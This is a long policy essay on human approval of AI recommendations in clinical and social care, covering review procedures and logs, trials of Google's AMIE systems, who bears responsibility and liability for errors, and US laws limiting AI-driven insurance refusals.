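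*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which is about AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, suggests that before buying software, hospitals check whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking clinical effect without human review, and that they not use it if neither can. This is a sensible minimum, but a system could pass by giving people a button to request a review, and a patient who doesn't know that software was involved won't press it. To establish that a system requires approval before action, the buyer also has to check whether its output can take effect when nobody requests a review.

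### When nobody answers

Approvers can miss a review because they are on holiday, ill or running late. Brodeur and colleagues gave physicians AMIE's summary and transcript before each appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, physicians said they'd had no chance to read them. This was partly because research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. The missed reviews mattered little because the patients still saw a doctor. Under a strict approval rule, nobody could have acted on the recommendation until someone had reviewed it.

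Many procedures set a deadline to prevent long waits. Mo, a chat assistant from the telehealth company Alan, assigns each conversation to a general practitioner, who has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. The procedure also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If the software goes ahead when time runs out, the approver has only a veto, because not responding counts as consent. The procedure could instead keep holding the action and pass the case to a second approver, who would have to be on the rota. Vedadi and colleagues note that the number of available clinicians limits this kind of near-real-time supervision.

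Holding an action until an expert approves it isn't always safe either. In many of Wu and colleagues' cases, doing nothing risked severe harm. In social care, the effect of a delay depends on whether the software recommends less care or more. If it proposes cutting a man's home care from 20 hours to 14, he keeps his 20 hours until somebody approves the cut, but if it proposes raising his hours from 14 to 20, he goes without the extra help while he waits. An agency could reasonably set a much shorter deadline for deciding on an increase.

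The procedure is hardest to apply in emergencies. When a clinician is with the patient, requiring approval does little harm, because the rule holds back only the software's recommendation and the clinician can still act on their own judgement. The danger is greater when the patient is alone at home with a chatbot. Someone with crushing chest pain can't wait for a physician to work through a queue of draft messages. Yet g-AMIE's definition of individual medical advice, read literally, would cover telling that person to go to hospital now, so the second agent might remove the advice they most need.

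The procedure therefore needs an exception, written in advance, under which the software tells the patient to call emergency services and alerts a staff member at once. Evidence on how well this works is thin. Brodeur and colleagues recruited only patients whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care, and AMIE didn't send anyone to an emergency department. Even so, supervising physicians spoke up three times, twice about possible emergencies. One asked about symptoms to rule out an urgent condition, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care.

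### What the log must hold

A log should let someone who wasn't involved work out what the software recommended, what the approver knew and what happened next. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system called Decision2Care that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option. A reviewer can then go through a missed diagnosis step by step, much as doctors do at a morbidity and mortality conference, where they discuss cases that went badly. Its developers have tested it only on past cases, so it is still unknown how clinicians would use such a record in practice.

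Those details cover the software's side. To reconstruct the approval as well, the log needs to hold:

- The original recommendation and the version of the software that produced it. Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE to a faster underlying model after 50 conversations, so half their patients used a different system from the other half.
- The information the software used, including the full conversation if there was one. Without the transcript, nobody could discover that the abdominal pain was missing from the note.
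- What triggered the review or, for a case that skipped it, which rule let it through. The log has to keep unflagged cases, because otherwise nobody can count the ones that the trigger missed.
- Who the approver was, in what role, and what the screen showed them.
- When the case arrived, when the approver opened it and when they decided.
- The decision, the reason for any change or refusal, and both the draft and the final text. Vedadi and colleagues could find out whether physicians' edits helped only because they had kept both versions.
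- What went out, to whom, and whether it arrived. An approved referral does nothing if the specialist never receives it.
- Missed deadlines, cases passed to someone else, and every use of the emergency exception.

Much of the approval log is sensitive information about staff as well as patients. Approvers may object to being timed, and may write shorter or more defensive reasons if they expect a lawyer to read them. But a hospital that drops the timings to keep staff happy loses an easy way to spot someone who approves a ten-page file in four seconds.

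### How g-AMIE performed

Vedadi and colleagues tested the procedure on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. All of them took the history by text, withheld individual advice, and wrote a note and a draft message.

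Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then acted as approvers. They didn't know whether g-AMIE or a person had done the interview, and the researchers told them to behave as though they were responsible for the patient. Finally, 19 independent physicians rated the results, and an automated grader checked the diagnoses against the known answers.

| Share of cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
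|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Approver accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Top diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Approver's edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged overall quality after review poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

The first row is less exact than it looks because a single rater judged each conversation, and people disagree about what counts as individual advice. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns of earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed 80% of the time. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would help. According to the rater, none of g-AMIE's conversations definitely contained advice, whereas 15% of the early-career physicians' did.

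Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Most of the saving probably came from g-AMIE also doing the interview, so this result is consistent with the finding that physicians saved no time when they checked AI-written reports. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' work, probably because its notes were longer.

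The results for edits weaken the case for approval most. Across 60 cases, physicians' edits to g-AMIE's work improved diagnostic quality in four (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in 43 (71.7%). The raters also judged that physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

The physicians may still have been useful, because diagnostic quality was only one of the things they were trying to improve. They often corrected invented details, added urgent referrals or warned patients about symptoms to watch for, and their edits improved g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up. They also shortened its notes by cutting the reasoning behind the diagnosis, which a rater might count as a loss. g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so there was more room for edits to make them worse. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this could be partly regression towards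 the mean. A change in average quality also doesn't measure how often reviewers catch serious mistakes.

Still, the trial gives little evidence that a physician's edits reliably improve a diagnosis. If g-AMIE's drafts were this good in ordinary practice, the strongest reasons to keep the approver would be to catch the occasional dangerous case and to have someone accountable for the decision.

The comparison between g-AMIE and the clinicians is weaker evidence. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses as they go, but here they had to withhold them and type everything, and they couldn't examine anyone. Neither they nor the approvers had special training for their tasks, and the approvers could only send a message or request a consultation. The patients were actors following a script. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs its authors. Vedadi and colleagues warn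 against using the results to judge how well the clinicians would do in real practice.

### Trials with real patients

Brodeur and colleagues' study is the closest follow-up, but it tested a different kind of control. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. At the end of the chat, this version of AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses itself. A physician watched each conversation live by screen sharing and could stop it if someone was at risk of harm, the patient became very distressed, AMIE's conversation might cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Under the definitions used here, this counts as watching with the power to interrupt rather than approval, because no one had to approve the diagnoses before patients received them.

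The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but zero stops in 100 conversations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans. The physicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective, but the physicians could examine the patient and read AMIE's summary, while AMIE had only the chat.

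*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a much larger trial in China, which randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot called PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it before seeing a specialist. PreA took a history and sent the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. According to *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, the trial analysed 2,069 patients, and consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Patients also found communication easier.

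Like g-AMIE, PreA took the history before the physician got involved, but every patient then met the specialist, who could ask about anything missing from the report. For the patient with abdominal pain, that might be a better safeguard than a transcript, because the specialist would probably ask where it hurt. PreA also saved physicians less time in absolute terms, at a little over a minute per patient, and required each patient to spend about three and a half minutes with the chatbot.

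None of these trials tested whether it is safer to withhold a diagnosis from real patients until a physician approves it. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) reports that Google's system can now conduct consultations by video, but again in simulations. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a US trial with Included Health that would compare conversational AI with standard practice for real patients. Google has since said that it launched the study. The announcement doesn't specify whether a clinician will have to approve the AI's advice before a patient receives it.

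## Who should be named as responsible, and for what?

Suppose a council's software recommends cutting a man's home care from 20 hours a week to 14. His social worker approves the cut, and a month later he falls while trying to wash without help. The social worker signed the form, so she is the obvious person to blame, and she may deserve it if she never asked whether he could wash by himself. But her managers may be responsible if they knew about similar falls and kept using the software. The supplier may be responsible if it designed the software to assume that anyone who lives with a relative gets help from them.

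The signature identifies who made the decision about this man, but not who was responsible for the software or for running it safely at the council. Nobody in the story could have corrected all three mistakes. The social worker couldn't have rewritten the software, and the supplier had never met the man.

### Three responsibilities

This table suggests who could hold each responsibility in an English hospital and in the social work team of a council, the local authority that arranges social care.

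| Responsible for | In a hospital | In a council | Must be able to | Not to blame for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision about this person | The treating clinician | The social worker who assessed the person | See the evidence; change, refuse or escalate the recommendation | A hidden fault that a careful colleague would also have missed |
| Running the system safely here | The executive who authorised it, advised by a clinical safety officer | The director of adult social services, advised by a clinical safety officer | Look for patterns of error, give staff time to review, suspend the system | One careless decision by an approver who had proper support |
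| The product | The manufacturer, or the hospital if it built the tool | The supplier, or the council if it built the tool | Test the product, disclose its known errors, correct them and warn users | Uses that it clearly warned against |

Approvers can't monitor how the AI performs across cases because they see one case at a time. A social worker who notices three odd recommendations in a month needs somewhere to report them. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, an NHS advice website, advises staff to report problems such as a pattern of incorrect diagnoses through their organisation's safety incident process.

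The excuses in the last column don't always apply. An approver who never opened the file can't claim that the fault was hidden. But if the employer allowed only two minutes for each file, much of the blame belongs to whoever set that limit. Duke Health's *Comment* lists what a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. The employer controls most of these.

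Doctors and social workers also answer to professional regulators, which can restrict or end their right to practise. These regulators have no such power over a software company, or over a manager who isn't a registered professional. Professional discipline therefore applies much more easily to the approver than to anyone else in the table.

### England's clinical safety officers

Two NHS standards already require a clinical safety officer to take on part of this responsibility. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* includes social care providers among those organisations. A hospital's AI system should therefore have one officer at the manufacturer and another at the hospital.

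*What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, NHS England's guidance for general practices, requires the clinical safety officer to be a senior clinician who is registered with a professional body and trained in clinical risk management. NHS England's consultation questions describe the requirement more broadly. They refer to someone registered as a health or care professional, and give social workers as an example. Under that wording, a council could appoint a social worker who has assessed people for home care.

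The officer's work centres on two documents. One is the hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients, what each could lead to, what safeguards exist and how much risk remains. For g-AMIE, Google's interviewing system, one hazard would be a note that omits a symptom the patient reported. This could lead to a missed diagnosis, and the safeguard is the transcript beside the note. The officer would have to judge how much the transcript helps, since a busy physician may read only the note.

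The second document, the clinical safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe to release. A manufacturer could be tempted to list "a clinician reviews the output" as the safeguard against nearly every hazard, which would make the approver responsible for faults in the product. A good safety officer would ask for evidence that clinicians who review the output catch the error in question.

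Organisations differ on whether the officer can stop a deployment. NHS England's consultation describes officers as giving clinical sign-off, but some trusts leave the final decision to managers. Under Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023, replaced by a new version in April 2026), the officer reported unacceptable hazards to senior managers and recommended whether a system should go live or stay in use. A project couldn't proceed with an unacceptable risk, but in exceptional cases even a "very high" remaining risk could count as acceptable if the clinical benefits justified it. At RDaSH, another NHS trust, the chief executive or the director of health informatics authorises deployment and accepts any remaining clinical risk on the organisation's behalf.

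Managers should answer for a decision to go ahead because they control the budget and staffing. But an officer who can only make recommendations shouldn't take the blame when managers ignore them. The Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys procedure gave its officers some protection by ruling out delivery targets that could conflict with their duty to give objective advice. It would also help if officers could suspend a system for a few days while managers decided, since patients may be at risk in the meantime.

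It is doubtful how much the standards achieve in practice. In answer to a freedom of information request (*FOI reply 3195*), James Paget University Hospitals said that 18 of its 352 health IT systems, about 5%, had safety case reports from both the manufacturer and the trust. The 352 may include clerical systems that didn't need them. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports on a 2026 study in *BMJ Innovations* that investigated low compliance across the NHS in England. The study left out adult social care, so it doesn't show whether councils do better or worse.

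The current versions of the standards date from 2018. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 identified important gaps, including AI governance. NHS England also consulted on whether to keep the officer's role, whether to define it further, and whether to extend the standards to organisational accountability. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* lists the consultation as closing on 11 September 2026. Organisations currently have to "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty than the "must comply" that newer legislation allows for future versions.

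### When nobody seems to be at fault

Even if someone is named for each of the three roles, a patient can suffer serious harm for which nobody deserves blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Suppose a trained model misses a rare cancer. The developers tested it properly but couldn't have predicted its output for this patient. The hospital followed its procedures, and the approver had no way to detect the mistake.

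Naming a responsible person can partly close the gap in responsibility, because someone who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to explain what happened, compensate the family and prevent a repeat. Manufacturers accept a similar duty when they recall a product they made carefully. A grieving family still won't know who was at fault, if anyone was.

Another mistake is to fill a gap in responsibility by naming whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and of the people who built it.

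One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

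The *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". The presidential commission described problems throughout the plant, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people hadn't failed. Yet the managers had known for weeks about the blockage the workers were trying to clear, and chose to keep the reactor running.

A physician who approves g-AMIE's note without seeing the transcript is in a similar position to those operators. If the note omits a symptom and the patient is harmed as a result, an investigator will find the physician's name on the approval.

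Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, so the idea doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. Her evidence, a few well-known accidents and how officials and journalists described them, shows that people can blame the wrong person but not how often they do. Approvers differ in how much control they have. The endocrinologist who scanned the thyroid nodule could look again or order a biopsy, whereas a nuclear plant operator couldn't look inside the reactor. An insurer's reviewer who has only a file and a score is more like the operator.

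### Does approval move responsibility from developers to doctors?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in a *BMJ* analysis that requiring a clinician's approval allows hospitals to introduce AI quickly, because the clinician is supposed to catch whatever the developers missed. But clinicians are already at the limits of their time and attention, and many of these tools work in ways they can't see. The rule therefore makes clinicians the final guarantors of the software's safety, though they have no means of ensuring it.

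Price (2026) writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that the idea that final responsibility belongs to the physician "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and ...". Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that current governance places responsibility on individuals and hides the institution's role. Medical Protection defends doctors and dentists against claims, so it has an interest in limiting their liability. In a 2025 article, it warns that treating the clinician as the ultimate safeguard overestimates how reliable people are, because stress, fatigue and commercial pressure already make human error a weakness in clinical safety.

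One reply is that doctors already answer for decisions based on tests they did not design. A doctor who orders a blood test can't inspect the laboratory's analyser. If the result shows a dangerously high potassium level in a patient who seems well, the doctor should consider whether the sample was faulty and repeat the test. If the analyser has been giving slightly wrong results all week, that is the laboratory's fault. Doctors handle test results without understanding the chemistry, and they could presumably learn to handle AI recommendations the same way.

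The comparison is fair, but it supports the doctors' case as much as it weakens it. Responsibility for blood tests works because the doctor shares it with others. The laboratory checks its machines, the manufacturer is responsible for the design, and the doctor usually knows roughly how often the test is wrong. Many AI tools, such as the unregulated risk scores that emergency departments build in-house, lack some of these safeguards. Rerunning the software may not help either, because it will often make the same mistake on the same scan.

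Approving an AI recommendation doesn't have to make the doctor solely liable. A court could hold the doctor responsible for ignoring an obvious error and the manufacturer responsible for the defect that caused it. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. These opinions have no legal force, but they show that even radiologists disagree among themselves about who should be responsible.

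Sharing liability is harder in practice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, explains that it is difficult to prove what caused an error when nobody can see how the model reached its output. A patient may find it easier to prove that a doctor signed something. Contracts may also protect the developer. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC (2026) that he expected AI companies to be in a better position to "immunize themselves from liability". Hospitals can guard against this by reading the liability clause before they buy.

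Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right about a hospital that relies on the doctor's signature instead of testing the software. But requiring approval doesn't make this shift in responsibility unavoidable, because a hospital can require a doctor to approve every recommendation and still hold the manufacturer to its safety case. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, a consultancy's response to the same problem, also accepts that clinicians will stay in the loop for many products, and asks manufacturers to design tools around clinicians' working day so that checking isn't just an extra step.

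### What mock jurors think of doctors who override AI

The endocrinologist in the *BMJ* case worries about liability if the tool turns out to be right. Experiments with mock jurors suggest this worry is reasonable.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who was being sued. The radiologist had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. More than 1,300 people took part (Medicine@Brown, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether the participant learned how often the AI was wrong.

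2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives results for four of the versions:

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
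| The AI flagged the abnormality, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In every scenario, the radiologist missed an abnormality and the patient suffered the same harm. Participants were considerably more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality. When the AI had also missed it, they were not significantly less likely to blame the radiologist than when no AI was used. They therefore judged radiologists more harshly for rejecting a correct AI finding than for approving an incorrect one.

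This gives doctors a reason for defensive approval, which means accepting a recommendation they doubt because an override would be harder to defend. The endocrinologist, for example, might send a patient with a harmless cyst for a biopsy. The approval would then look like agreement in the hospital's records, and anyone who counted overrides would conclude that the tool was performing well.

The study doesn't show that defensive approval is legally safer. In both cases, the radiologist missed a real abnormality, so participants never judged a doctor who had accepted a false alarm and injured a healthy patient with an unnecessary procedure. They also received much less detail than a real jury would. They decided only whether the radiologist was liable, so the results don't show how they would have divided the blame between the radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer.

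Disclosing the AI's error rates seems to help radiologists. As the table shows, fewer participants blamed the radiologist for making the same mistake as the AI once they knew how often its all-clears were wrong. AJMC reports that participants were also less likely to side with the patient when they learned how many of the AI's alarms were false, presumably because disagreeing with a tool that often raises false alarms seems more reasonable. A hospital that keeps good records of the AI's error rates could therefore give its doctors evidence to use in their defence.

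The order in which the radiologist reads the scan and sees the AI's result may matter too. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it as abnormal. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. In both versions, the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with about 53% for the one who read it twice.

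This suggests that doctors can override AI with less legal risk if they record their own opinion first. But the study changed two things at once, so participants may instead have given the radiologist credit for looking again. Reading every scan twice also takes time that many departments don't have.

### Treatment decisions, and judges who are doctors

Radiologists in the United States face lay juries, but in many countries courts rely heavily on medical experts. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied the judgments of both laypeople and physicians. Their final sample included 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended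 a standard or nonstandard dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. On average, US adults rated accepting it 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74, German adults 5.24 and 4.73, and German physicians 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent in each group. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had found the same pattern among 2,000 US adults.

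A doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave unusual treatment, which could by itself explain the lower rating. But the AI's support also mattered to US adults and German physicians, who rated the same nonstandard dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. German adults' ratings did not differ significantly.

Even the lowest of these ratings is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants didn't on average regard an override as reckless. The experiment used a single invented case. The physicians came from four academic hospitals and may have less forensic experience than court-appointed experts. The experiment also assumed that the patient had already been harmed. A doctor deciding whether to override has to consider how likely harm is, and a correct override may prevent the lawsuit.

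If real courts behave similarly, the pressure to approve will be strongest when the software gives conventional advice. Some patients most need an approver willing to disagree in these same cases, because conventional advice can be wrong for a patient with an unusual history. A hospital could reduce the pressure by promising in writing to support any doctor who overrides the software and records a clinical reason, but it would have to keep that promise even when the software turned out to be right.

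## What does the law require?

No single law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a qualified person to approve every AI recommendation about someone's care. Insurance laws restrict who may refuse cover, product laws set conditions for selling medical software, the EU's AI Act governs how organisations oversee high-risk systems, and data protection laws give people rights over automated decisions about them. The same software can therefore need a professional's approval in one use but not in another. An insurer in California can't let software refuse cover for an operation on the grounds that it is unnecessary, but that law doesn't apply to a hospital that uses software to advise a surgeon on whether the operation is needed.

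### Refusals of insurance cover

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) took effect in January 2025. It prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

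California already allowed only competent professionals to make these refusals, so the bill's main change was to apply that rule explicitly to software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) records that three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless legislators removed the requirement for a professional's final approval; the legislators kept it. The document also cites a lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off payment for rehabilitation.

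California also requires an insurer that refuses a request to send the doctor a written notice with the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The insurer normally has five business days to decide, or at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health.

These deadlines matter because a patient waiting for permission goes without the treatment, just as if the insurer had refused. Patients already receiving care have more protection, because the insurer can't end that care until the treating provider has agreed to a suitable plan.

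SB 1120 doesn't apply to refusals for reasons other than medical necessity, such as the policy not covering a treatment. Insurers' ordinary staff can approve requests. The AI rules apply to Medi-Cal managed care plans, which serve people on low incomes, only to the extent that the state obtains any necessary federal approvals.

Other states have since passed similar laws with different wording. The table's details for Arizona and Nebraska come from the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), and those for Georgia, Iowa and Utah come from the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The rest come from the laws themselves.

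| Rule for refusals based on medical necessity | States | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Only a licensed professional may refuse, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | California; Washington, from June 2026 | How closely the professional must look |
| The reviewer must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on another source's recommendation | Arizona; Utah, from January 2027 | How anyone could prove that a reviewer relied on the software |
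| AI may not be the sole basis for the decision | Nebraska; Iowa, from July 2026 | How much else the decision must rest on |
| A licensed professional must review and approve the refusal | Colorado, from January 2027 | What counts as a review |
| A clinical peer must take part in the review, and AI must not supersede their judgement | Georgia, from January 2027 | How much the peer has to do |
| Software may not make the refusal "wholly or partly" | Texas, for plans issued or renewed from January 2026 | Whether recommending a refusal counts as partly making it |

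Banning AI as the "sole basis" for a decision is probably the weakest of these rules. If a doctor reads the software's refusal, glances at the patient's age and signs, the insurer can argue that the decision rested on more than AI. Arizona and Utah go further and require the reviewer to form an independent opinion. But when a reviewer agrees with the software, the records may not show whether they studied the file first.

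An early draft of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would have stopped reviewers from using an automated system "in any way" to suggest or recommend a refusal. The final law, passed in 2025, only stops them from using such a system to make the decision to refuse, wholly or partly. The change suggests that reviewers may still take advice from software, though a court could decide that a reviewer who always accepts the advice has let the software make part of the decision. The law also permits AI for administrative support and fraud detection.

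Several states deliberately let software approve requests by itself. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) allows algorithms to process and approve requests, but requires human review before a request is refused on medical necessity. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) also allows AI to speed up approvals. This is a sensible way to use reviewers' limited time if wrongful refusals are the main danger. But it doesn't protect a patient who suffers a complication from an unnecessary operation that the insurer agreed to pay for. In that case, the treating doctor is the only professional who has considered whether the operation was needed.

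Like California, Washington delayed protection for some of its poorest patients. Its legislature stated in the act that it intended to include managed care organisations "as soon as feasible", because people with public insurance deserve the same protection as those with commercial cover.

Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pays for help at home with tasks such as dressing and eating, and states use algorithms to decide who qualifies. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) explain in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* that people's main protection is an appeal once they have lost that help. Even a successful appeal doesn't change the algorithm, so the next person has to appeal against the same mistake.

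### Medicare's rules and its AI trial

Medicare, the US federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has two forms. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, while the government pays providers directly under Original Medicare.

Before a Medicare Advantage plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, federal regulations require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review and approve the decision. The plan must also consider the individual patient's circumstances, so it can't refuse care simply because an algorithm predicts that similar patients recover sooner. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes federal guidance on insurers' use of AI as relatively sparse beyond these limits on Medicare Advantage plans.

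Original Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until 2026. On 1 January, the government began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help assess requests for selected services, including implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services requires appropriately licensed clinicians to make every recommendation not to pay. The trial excludes emergencies, services that only hospital inpatients can receive, and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk.

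The companies have a financial reason to refuse requests. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that they can earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. CMS takes the payment back if the patient wins an appeal, and can cut payments for inaccurate or late decisions. But a company may still earn money from a wrongful refusal if nobody appeals and CMS doesn't find the mistake.

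Records from the first months suggest that delay was at least as serious a problem as careless review, and a rule about who may refuse a request doesn't prevent delay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the records by suing CMS. Writing for the EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says they show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. According to Hanson, CMS told the New Jersey contractor in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when initial decisions were due within three. The letters Hanson describes don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

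Use of the targeted services has fallen. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. Epidural steroid injections, a treatment for back pain, fell by 15.0%, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. They also measured the effect of the programme as a whole, so the fall could come from having to ask permission, regardless of whether a person or a machine answers the request.

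The legal position of the WISeR trial is unsettled. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the rule. Hanson reported in November that the temporary funding law that left the trial running would expire on 11 December.

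### Federal moves against state AI laws

The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws in general. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation can override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that none of the main attempts had become a statute by late November. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

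A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override some state rules on AI developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would leave states free to regulate organisations that use AI. An insurer that buys software to review requests counts as a user, so the state laws on refusals would probably remain in force.

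The executive order doesn't seem to have discouraged the states. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counted more than 240 health AI bills across 43 states in the first months of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025.

### Software for clinicians

US product law gives manufacturers a reason to let clinicians check their software's recommendations, but doesn't require clinicians to check them. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify.

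The thyroid tool in the *BMJ* case would therefore be a device. A program that suggests a drug, shows which guideline it followed and lists the test results it used might be exempt. The test concerns what the manufacturer lets the doctor check, so the software can still be exempt if a doctor accepts the suggestion without reading the guideline, although the doctor may have been negligent.

Device regulation also only partly replaces the missing review. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* explains that the FDA requires many AI systems to meet safety and efficacy standards before sale, but still relies on clinicians to check individual recommendations. Developers disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. For the rest, a doctor couldn't tell from the disclosures whether the developers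 had tested the system on enough patients like the one being treated.

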